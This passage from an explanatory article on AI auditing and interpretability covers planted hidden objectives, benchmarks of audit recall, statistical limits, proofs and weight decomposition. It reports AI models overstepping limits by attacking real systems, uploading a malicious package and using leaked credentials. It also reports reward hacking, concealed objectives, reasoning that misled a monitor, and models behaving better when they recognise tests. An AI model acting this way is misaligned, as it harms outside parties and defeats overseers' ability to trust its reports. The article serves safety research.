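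Yin and colleagues consider false connections generally worse than missing ones. That is reasonable for someone who wants a clean diagram to study. Missing connections matter more to an auditor who has to rule out a hidden cause, because further tests can expose a false connection, but the auditor can't test a connection that the diagram omits.

Recall also depends on the cutoff for including a connection. A looser cutoff includes more of the planted connections but also more false ones. Researchers can avoid choosing a cutoff by reporting the AUC, which measures how well a search ranks planted connections above the others. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, did this with a planted circuit for the indirect-object task. The best method, a version of EAP-IG, scored 0.81, compared with 0.44 for random rankings. A high AUC doesn't guarantee high recall at the cutoff a researcher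 uses.

This design tests circuit searches more directly than faithfulness scores can, since Geng and colleagues found that on InterpBench tasks, too, those scores are sometimes higher for the worse circuit. But each network is tiny and performs a single task. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders on them, because the networks have too few features for the results to mean much.

### A hidden objective and four teams

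An auditor usually wants to know why a model behaves as it does, which a list of connections may not explain. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a test closer to this problem, in which one group of researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective and four other teams tried to find it.

The objective was to please reward models. The researchers made up 52 flaws that reward models might have, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it. They trained the model on documents that described these flaws as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five. Those five were linked to the rest only by the claim that reward models have these flaws, so the researchers concluded that the model had learned a general objective and not just 47 separate habits. They also trained it not to admit its motive.

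The four teams knew none of this, and they had different levels of access to the model and its training data. After an open investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the model's other bad behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and the one with no access to the training data failed.

This result suggests that the data was crucial, but four teams are too few to establish that. If one team was going to fail for unrelated reasons, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without the data. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance.

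The successful teams all found the small set of documents about reward-model flaws. They could then read the 52 flaws in the documents or prompt the model to list everything it had learned about them. Their high recall therefore depended on a written list, which an ordinary model's training data may not contain.

### What the interpretability tools added

The best-performing team found the documents after 90 minutes of work by one researcher. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the sparse autoencoder features it activated. One feature responded most strongly to training documents about reward-model flaws.

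The team seemed to have extracted knowledge that the model was hiding. Anthropic then tested a simpler explanation. The sentence and the documents both discuss unwanted behaviour in AI systems, so a search engine that ranks texts by similarity of meaning might find the documents without looking inside the model. The search engine worked equally well with the same sentence as the query.

The sparse autoencoder did better when the investigation started from the odd behaviour. A search for documents similar to the chocolate omelette recipe found only more recipes. But while the model wrote that recipe, features for reward-model flaws were active alongside the features for cooking. Turning the reward-model features on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

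Interpretability therefore contributed a causal link between a particular behaviour and the documents that explained it. Reading the training data could provide the list of flaws but not this link. The evidence is one example, and Anthropic says its work so far does not settle whether interpretability helps with audits in practice.

AI agents have since replayed the game, which gives a better estimate of how often an investigation fails. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved it in 13% of runs. The agent tended to fixate on early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The planted objective was the same in both cases, so recall depends on how the investigation is run as well as on the tools.

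### Comparing tools on 56 altered models

A single altered model can't show whether a tool works on other kinds of hidden behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, for *AuditBench*. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others need a particular context, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on documents that describe it and others on conversations that demonstrate it. They also trained the models not to confess, at two strengths, which brought the total to 56 models.

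The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It always had ordinary chat access, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run, it submitted ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. Each tool had 896 runs, 16 per model.

| Access | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
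| Chat and writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and continuing a prepared start to an answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and any one of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools only change how the investigator prompts the model. They worked well when a helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results at once. Without this help, they did no better than chat alone.

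The interpretability tools were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which describe internal activity in ordinary language. On the models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. They made little difference on the corresponding models that learned from conversations. On the models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

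Results on individual models were more encouraging. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when users asked about specific laws. The investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with activation oracles. In the autoencoder runs, features related to AI governance led the investigator to ask about AI policy and find the bias.

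No interpretability tool helped the investigator with a model that gave researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback. Three of the five tools read the model's activity on 50 fixed, general prompts, which may never have triggered the behaviour. When the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the investigator succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. As with circuits, a tool's recall depends on the inputs the researchers choose.

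### When the investigator does not use the evidence

Some investigations failed even though a tool had exposed the evidence. One model wrote code that appeared to solve impossible problems but only stored the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder found closely related features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for stored answers. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy.

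Extra tools can also distract investigators. Those that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue Petri's suggestions. Steering towards honesty often made models admit to faults they did not have. Many investigators never used a tool they were offered, including in two thirds of the runs that offered the raw-text tool without a helper.

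Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator. They told a model what the planted behaviour was and asked it whether each output pointed to that behaviour. Recognising evidence of a known behaviour is easier than forming the right hypothesis from the same output. Suppose a tool exposes clear evidence in 80 of 100 altered models, and the investigator identifies the behaviour in only half of those 80. The tool's recall is 80%, but the audit finds only 40 of the planted behaviours. Someone who relies on the audit needs to know how many behaviours it finds, while the tool's recall is useful for showing that a better investigator could find more with the same tool.

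### From planted causes to natural ones

These success rates may overstate how well the tools work on ordinary models. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's activity, whereas a behaviour that emerges during normal training may be more spread out. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* supports this concern. It compared altered models with the originals and found that keeping only the strongest direction of change in the weights could isolate a planted behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results can vary greatly with how researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether a tool's benefit carries over to behaviours that arise naturally.

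The auditors also know there is something to find. *Distill to Detect* (2026) used AuditBench's investigator to look for planted preferences, such as a fondness for owls. The investigator was told that the model might contain an inserted behaviour and that it should look for a biased preference, but not which one. An auditor of an ordinary model has neither clue and may stop sooner.

All 56 AuditBench models contain a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't show how often an investigator would raise a false alarm about an unaltered model. Having ten guesses adds to the problem, because a run can succeed with nine of them wrong. With an ordinary model, there would be no known answer to check the guesses against, so the auditor would need to test all ten.

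A model labelled as having a planted behaviour can also show it only weakly, which makes a tool look worse than it is. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unaltered Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed, and the paper's own auditing method worked on all seven. Without the screening, if the method had failed on the other six, its recall would have been 7/13, or 54%, partly because some models barely showed the behaviour.

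The usual reply to doubts about planted causes is that if a tool can't find them, we have no reason to believe it can find natural ones. Gupta and colleagues argue this for InterpBench, saying that methods that fail on its tiny networks will not give faithful results on the largest language models. The argument is strong when the planted cause is easier to find than the natural one, because we would need a special reason to trust a tool on a circuit of thousands of connections if it misses one connection in a circuit of two.

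But a tool sometimes fails on a planted cause because of how researchers built the test. Gupta and colleagues found that their training left the networks with very small gradients, which may explain why some gradient-based searches did badly. In *MIB*, measuring the effect of each connection exactly gave an AUC of only 0.28 on the planted circuit, worse than random, though the same method was the best on GPT-2 Small's indirect-object task. The researchers used fewer examples for this slow method, which may account for part of the failure. Altered models can also be harder to audit than ordinary ones when they have been trained not to confess their quirks, since many natural quirks come without such training. A failure on a planted cause should therefore count heavily against a tool unless the researchers can trace it to the way they built the test.

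A success supports a claim only about causes similar to the planted ones. In AuditBench, the average success rate across all tools was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, though both types had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which type a natural behaviour would resemble. To audit the file-deleting agent, researchers could use several training methods to plant a habit of clearing folders in copies of that agent, then confirm that each copy has the habit. They could mix these with unaltered copies, without telling the auditors how many of each there are, and report the number of false alarms and the recall for each training method.

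## Putting a limit on what could have been missed

The share of planted causes that a tool finds does not limit how much it could have missed in an ordinary model. Methods for setting such a limit range from the weakest, which sample the parts or inputs that a trace leaves out, to the strongest, which try to account for every weight in the network.

### Ablating random sets of the remaining parts

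Testing every part of a model separately is often too slow. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Researchers therefore use gradients to estimate the effects of all the parts at once, test the highest-ranked parts directly, and treat the rest as unimportant.

These estimates can miss important parts. If an attention head already gives almost all its weight to one token, a tiny change to its input has almost no effect, so the estimate is close to zero even though a larger change could shift its attention to another token. A part's direct and indirect effects can also nearly cancel in the estimate even when the real effects don't.

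Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, reduced both problems and added a check on the parts that still ranked as unimportant. The check picks a random set of these parts, replaces their activity with activity from another prompt, and measures the change in the output. After many repetitions, each part has been in some sets and absent from others, which gives an estimate of its effect:

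*estimated effect = average change with the part in the set − average change without it*

Suppose the estimate for one part is 0.10, with a standard error of 0.10. With 95% confidence, the true effect is below about 0.10 + 1.64 × 0.10 = 0.26. The highest such limit among the remaining parts applies to all of them. In a test on a single pair of prompts, the limit fairly soon reflected the largest effect that the gradient estimates had missed. In a test over many prompts, the estimates had missed no large effect, and the limit kept falling with more samples.

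The method assumes that the effects of different parts roughly add up, which isn't true of backup routes. Suppose ablating two untraced parts together lowers an answer's score by 2.0, but ablating either alone has no effect. If every part has a 1% chance of being in a set, the estimated effect of each of the two is 0.01 × 2.0 = 0.02, which looks negligible. With a 50% chance, the estimate is 1.0. Larger sets therefore expose backups better, though they also disturb the model more.

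Averaging over prompts can also hide a part's effect. Kramár and colleagues saw a few parts that mattered only for a particular word, such as one name. An effect of 2.0 on one prompt in 100, and zero on the others, averages 0.02, so a reviewer who wants to explain a single decision needs a limit for that prompt.

### What 300 cases without a failure can rule out

Reviewers can sample decisions as well as parts. For each one, they ablate everything outside the trace and count a failure if the model's decision changes. Suppose they find no failures in 300 independent cases. If the true failure rate is *r*, the chance of this result is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

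*r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%*

Over a million decisions, a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures. A good shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of cases:

| Independent cases without a failure | 95% upper limit | Failures this allows in a million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

This assumes that the check detects every failure. If trials with planted causes suggest that it detects only half of them, the limit for 300 cases doubles to 2%.

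The cases must also be independent. If the 300 decisions come from ten runs of the file-deleting agent, they are not fully independent, because decisions in the same run share instructions, files and earlier mistakes. In the worst case, they count as only ten independent cases, and the upper limit is 26%.

A sample of 300 independent runs can easily miss a rare failure. If the agent deletes the wrong files in one of every 500 runs, there is a 55% chance that it won't do so in any of the 300.

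The limit applies only to decisions that arise in the same way as the sample. Suppose a certain phrase makes the agent skip asking for confirmation, through a route the trace doesn't capture, and the phrase appears in one in ten million ordinary requests. The 1% limit is correct for ordinary requests, but an attacker who knows the phrase can put it in every request. Similarly, if reviewers choose 300 cases because the graphs are easy to read, the result sets no limit for the other cases.

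### Looking for the inputs where a circuit fails

Faithfulness scores are usually averages, so a circuit can score well and still fail badly on some prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from the full model. Two of the circuits came from GPT-2 Small, one for choosing "Mary" and one for completing a range of years. The third came from a four-layer model and names the next function parameter in Python documentation.

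For each task, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 others that supplied the replacement activity, and measured the KL divergence between the circuit and the model for all million pairs. They also ran a milder version in which the two prompts in a pair shared details such as the place and the object.

| Task | Mean, similar prompts | Largest, similar prompts | Mean, any prompts | Largest, any prompts |
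|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 0.59 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 1.38 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Range of years | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

The name circuit did worst on prompts that looked harmless. In one, Justin gave a kiss to someone after going to a house with Erica. The full model chose "Erica", while the circuit's top answer was "them". Kisses and necklaces appeared often among the worst cases, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The prompts used only eight objects, and other objects might expose further gaps.

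For Python documentation, seven of the ten worst pairs took their replacement activity from the same prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit often answered "file", although the original prompt contained no such parameter. The researchers had introduced this wrong answer through the replacement activity, so the test may exaggerate what the circuit lacks, but it does show that activity outside the circuit can override the circuit. The circuit for the years task did much better. Its top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases with any prompts.

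This search took the worst cases from a random sample of fixed templates, so someone who optimised the prompts could probably find worse ones. A sample can set an upper limit on a high percentile, but not on the maximum. By the formula uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derive, 1,049 independent cases are enough to be 95% sure that the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile, but the worst 1% of cases can still be arbitrarily bad. Because their million pairs reused the same prompts, they treated the pairs as only 1,000 independent cases when they calculated their confidence.

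### Statistical tests of the circuit hypothesis

The circuit hypothesis is the idea that a small subnetwork carries out each of a model's capabilities. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned it into three strict tests. Each starts with a null hypothesis, a claim that researchers keep unless the data make it very unlikely:

| Test | Null hypothesis |
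|---|---|
| Equivalence | On a random prompt, the circuit has a 40–60% chance of outscoring the full model |
| Independence | Without the circuit, the rest of the model gets scores unrelated to the full model's |
| Minimality | Removing a connection from the circuit matters more than removing a randomly added one usually does |

The independence test is the most useful for finding missing routes. If the two sets of scores are related, the rest of the model still has information about the task.

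Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. Two came from networks compiled from known programs, and the others included the induction circuit, which continues repeated text:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing the right name | Fail | Fail | Fail |
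| Range of years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Failing a test is stronger evidence than passing one. All three null hypotheses assume that the circuit is ideal, so a flawed circuit can pass if the sample is too small to reveal the flaw. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that scored 5 points too high on half the prompts and 5 points too low on the rest would pass.

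Kramár and colleagues use the opposite null hypothesis, that an important part is missing from the list, and keep it until they have enough data to reject it. That is the better starting point for a safety claim, because a small sample then leads to a high limit on what could have been missed instead of making the check easy to pass.

Shi and colleagues' easier tests also require positive evidence. In one, the null hypothesis is that the proposed circuit is more faithful than a random circuit at most 90% of the time. To reject this at the 5% level, the circuit must beat at least 96 of 100 random circuits. The circuits for names and years did so even when the random circuits had 90% of the model's connections. Both were therefore far from random, but Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the name circuit's connections and half of the year circuit's with little loss of faithfulness.

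### Turning an explanation into a proof

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of small transformers to prove lower limits on the models' accuracy at outputting the largest of a few numbers. They turned the explanations into verifiers, which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes as programs that take a model's weights and return a worst-case limit on its performance.

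The simplest verifier runs the model on every input. This requires no understanding of the model, but it quickly becomes impractical as inputs get longer. If each position can hold any of 64 numbers, there are about 17 million inputs of length four and more than a billion billion of length ten. An explanation of how the model works shortens the proof by covering many inputs at once.

Suppose a model reads two digits and has to output the larger. According to the researchers' explanation, an attention head gives most of its attention weight to the larger digit, then adds 10 times each digit's attention weight to that digit's logit. The researchers also prove from the model's parameters that everything outside this explanation can change the difference between any two logits by at most 3.

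| Digits | Number of inputs | Least weight on larger digit | Worst-case lead of right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 | 1.0 | 10 − 0 − 3 = 7 |
| Differ by 2 or more | 72 | 0.8 | 8 − 2 − 3 = 3 |
| Differ by 1 | 18 | 0.6 | 6 − 4 − 3 = −1 |

The lead is positive for 82 of the 100 inputs, so the model's accuracy is at least 82%. It may be 100%, but the explanation isn't good enough to prove it. If the researchers understood enough of the model to lower the 3 to 1, the worst-case lead in the last row would be 1 and the proof would cover every input.

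An attribution graph can leave out a mechanism without lowering its scores. A compact proof assigns the worst possible value to everything unexplained, so a gap in the explanation lowers the guarantee. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on models from 151 random seeds and found that more faithful explanations led to tighter limits, and that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the model.

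The same strictness makes the method hard to scale. Suppose 20 unexplained parts can each shift the result by 0.5 in either direction. If the directions are random, the total shift will typically be about 2, but a proof has to allow for a total of 10. Errors from one layer also affect the next. Gross and colleagues call this compounding of structureless errors a key challenge.

Full proofs of this kind have been limited to toy models. In September 2026, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* still described the work on models that pick the largest number as the closest formal attempt to its own. That paper certifies that findings about attention hold under small changes to an input, in synthetic transformers of up to four layers. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check claims about circuits or find counterexamples, but only within a declared set of inputs.

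*BlockCert* (2025) certifies TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, block by block. The proof checker Lean has confirmed a theorem about how the blocks' errors combine. However, the error limits for individual blocks come from measurements, so the error on an untested input could exceed them.

### Splitting the weights into pieces

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights, rather than its activity on particular inputs, into pieces that have to add up to the original:

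*weight matrix = sum of simple pieces + remainder*

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) tested an early version on toy models with known mechanisms. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into pieces that each read one direction in the model's activity and write along another. A piece does nothing if the activity has no component in the direction it reads, so most pieces should be unnecessary at any given token. A second network learns to predict which ones are needed.

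Training requires the model's output to stay the same when any combination of the unneeded pieces is weakened or removed. A test that removes all the unneeded pieces together could miss two pieces that cancel each other out. Removing only one of them changes the output, so both count as needed. This stricter rule also excludes a lookup table with a separate piece for every training text, because those pieces would interfere with one another on other texts. Since researchers cannot try every combination, a search algorithm looks for the most damaging ones during training.

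The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 were needed at each token. Running the model on all the pieces without the remainder gave a loss of 2.72, close to the original model's 2.71. Using only the needed pieces gave a loss of 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training, so those pieces did not fully account for each output.

A longer search also found combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces that changed the output drastically:

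| Steps in the search | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but argue that complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, because a search can combine noise from many inactive pieces into a large effect that would almost never occur in practice. They do not know how much robustness is enough, so for now anyone who claims that the remaining pieces don't matter should report how many search steps they used to test that claim.

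Much of the 67-million-parameter model also remains unexplained. Bushnaq and colleagues studied only a few behaviours and did not decompose the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. They have not worked out how the pieces interact in the model's nonlinear steps. The pieces can add up exactly to the model's weights before anyone understands what each piece does, just as the terms behind a logit can.

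The team called the approach "more-or-less ready" for models people care about in a post on the forum LessWrong (2026). Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) give reasons for doubt in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They applied the approach to single weight matrices from three larger models, then showed a language model four texts that activated one piece of a matrix and a fifth that activated another. The language model had to pick the odd one out, and random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. It picked correctly 37% of the time for GPT-2 Small, 20% for Gemma 2 2B and 22% for Qwen3-8B.

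With Cao and colleagues' own method, the judge was right 57 to 68% of the time. The method ties each piece to a feature in the model's activity and trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output. But it doesn't require the pieces to add up to the original weights, and that requirement was the main reason to expect better coverage. By September 2026, the method had covered all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 Small but only one matrix of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B. Even in GPT-2 Small, the researchers only partly understood several of the pieces in the well-studied circuit for names.

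Decomposing only what the model uses for chosen inputs takes less computation. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, put everything else into one large catch-all piece. They extracted the part of a four-layer model that handles CSS, a language for styling web pages, with about 7% of the computation the full decomposition had needed. In a 12-layer model, they removed and rewired memorised text with negligible effects on other inputs. The catch-all shows where the explanation stops, but it could still contain a hidden cause.

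### Training a model to have small circuits

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers require less of this work because they are trained to be simpler. After each training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Across 20 simple coding tasks, the sparse models' circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

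One circuit was clear enough to predict the model's mistakes. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.07. After 20 tokens, one open bracket gives 1/20 = 0.05 and two give 2/20 = 0.10, so the model gets both cases right. But in a nested list of 100 tokens, two open brackets give only 0.02, and the model predicts one closing bracket instead of two. An extra open bracket in a comment can make it predict two instead of one. Gao and colleagues confirmed both kinds of failure, and found that ordinary models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists.

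Even these circuits have many connections that the explanation doesn't cover. The four main components of the circuit for closing quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine. The six channels in the simplified bracket circuit have 283 connections, and the parts the researchers left out have another 1,217. They think it would be hard to trace the bracket circuit without already knowing the task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights, though not all, can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

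Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect sparse models to ever match the most capable models.

They therefore trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into a four-layer ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar experiment on a second task had a weaker effect. They suggest training bridged models only on narrow but important tasks, such as those involving deception. As with transcoders, researchers would still have to check that the sparse model takes the same steps as the ordinary one.

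## Relying on a partial trace in a safety decision

No method can yet account for everything in a large model, so anyone deciding whether to release such a model has to rely on partial traces. How far a partial trace can support the decision depends on whether it found a problem. If it shows that the file-deleting agent has a habit of clearing folders, and suppressing the habit stops the deletions, the developer can act on that even if 90% of the computation is unexplained. The finding has to be accurate, which ablation can test, but the trace doesn't need high coverage.

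If the trace finds no such habit, its value depends on how often it would have found one. Suppose reviewers start with a 10% suspicion that the agent has a hidden cause of unauthorised deletions, and their method never raises a false alarm. After a search that finds nothing, the remaining suspicion depends on the method's recall:

| Recall | Chance of a hidden cause after finding nothing |
|---|---|
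| 95% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

Finding no problem in a search with 10% recall should barely change what the reviewers believe. If they don't know the recall, they can't say how reassuring the result is.

### What drove the models' actions in the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that three of its models had gained access to real computer systems during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve secret data. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. At the time, Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation.

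Anthropic revised that explanation in a longer assessment in September, and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' own statements. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of those systems leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. In its written reasoning, the model mostly described all of this as a simulation.

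The model could recognise the evidence that the systems were real. When the investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the run in isolation, the copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly included this judgement for only 1% of its actions.

To test whether the stated belief drove the behaviour, the investigators edited the transcript just before the model committed to the upload, adding signs that the internet was real, and let the model continue from there. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside the test network in about 45% of replays, as it had without the edit. In one replay, it wrote that it might be seeing the real package index and was "proceeding regardless". Only an explicit statement that the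 host was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, though the model then looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

A reminder of which systems were in scope had a large effect, but it faded quickly. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder, and in none without a reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model continued partly because it had already started.

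The written claim that the internet was simulated therefore seems to have had little influence on Mythos 5's decision, like the traced paths in the score example that could be removed without changing the answer. A developer who accepted the claim as the reason for the decision might have tried to prevent a repeat by making real systems somewhat easier to recognise, but the replays suggest this would have failed.

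The same claim mattered much more in another incident, where an internal research model broke into a third party's system and stopped after it recognised a real company's name. When the investigators replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It always stopped when they started its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, and never stopped when they started it with a statement that the internet was simulated. The same justification can therefore appear in two transcripts but be decisive in only one.

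These replays began partway through a run, so harmful steps already in the transcript may have made the model more likely to continue. In the longer replays, another Claude model also had to simulate the tool outputs. Despite these limits, the replays tested causes directly, which is not possible by reading the transcript alone.

Anthropic also used two readouts, a template lens and natural language autoencoders, to look for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down. The lens showed words such as "perhaps" slightly elevated at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. For 44 of the 234 actions where the written reasoning described the environment as simulated, the autoencoders' descriptions suggested that it was real.

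Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own. The control showed that most of the 11.6% would have been there anyway. The autoencoders also described some of the model's later answers as rationalisation, but the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the descriptions may only have restated the text. The readouts give reason to doubt that the written reasoning was complete, but they don't establish what the model believed.

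### Acting before the cause is known

Anthropic never found a single root cause of what it calls biased reasoning, the habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, but it made changes anyway. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, describes new containment and monitoring measures, tests based on the incidents, and expanded training on tasks where the right response is to accept that the task is impossible.

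Anthropic had left early versions of those training tasks out of the final Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. To see whether leaving them out mattered, researchers took a checkpoint from the middle of Mythos 5's training and trained it further with a wider set of such tasks. They scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 in 12 simulated scenarios. The median was 6 for the checkpoint, 4 for the final Mythos 5 and 2 for the version with more of these tasks. Justifying the added tasks did not require a trace of the mechanism, because the researchers could measure how the tasks affected the behaviour they wanted to reduce.

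It is harder to tell whether the problem has gone. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right. The 30% figure may therefore overstate the danger they pose, but it can't show that they would behave well on the real internet.

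### How a search can find nothing and be wrong

Anthropic had seen no warning of misbehaviour this severe in its pre-release tests. None of them included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. Reading the models' internal activity more thoroughly on those tests might not have helped, because the tests lacked the circumstances that produced the behaviour.

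The search for other incidents had a similar gap. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts but omitted a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found those runs in August, and they contained a fourth incident. It then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

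Finding all four is encouraging, but four known cases are a small test of recall. Even if the cases were independent, a search with 47% recall would find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). They were also similar, since all four came from evaluations built by the same outside partner. The second scan, unlike the first, had a very wide scope, so the main uncertainty is how often it would miss a different kind of incident.

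A monitor can also miss a problem because it relies on the model's own account. Anthropic tested a language-model monitor that reviews transcripts after the fact, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the written claim that the targets were simulated. When the monitor couldn't see the written reasoning, it flagged about 50%. But hiding the reasoning would not always work, because the monitor flagged the internal research model only when that model wrote about the harm it had caused.

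A clean result can be even less informative when the model recognises the test. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe how Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activity, the rate rose to about 8%. The subtraction only partly solved the problem, so the true rate could be higher. But it showed that the 0% was misleading, even though the researchers understood very little of the rest of the model.

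The same question came up after an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI ran one security challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among Mythos 5's 43. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or awareness of being tested. If the models behaved better because they knew they were being tested, the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

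### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it can't cause serious harm, because it has no tendency to do so, or because safeguards would stop it. A trace that shows no sign of a problem supports only the claim about the model's tendencies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines all three arguments in its section on misalignment, meaning cases where a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. It claims, among other things, that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe, undetected misalignment is very unlikely to affect all of a model's behaviour, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

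The report's overall rating of this risk was low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, points out that the previous rating was "very low". Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in certain contexts and be harder to find than expected. Either would lower the recall of its tests.

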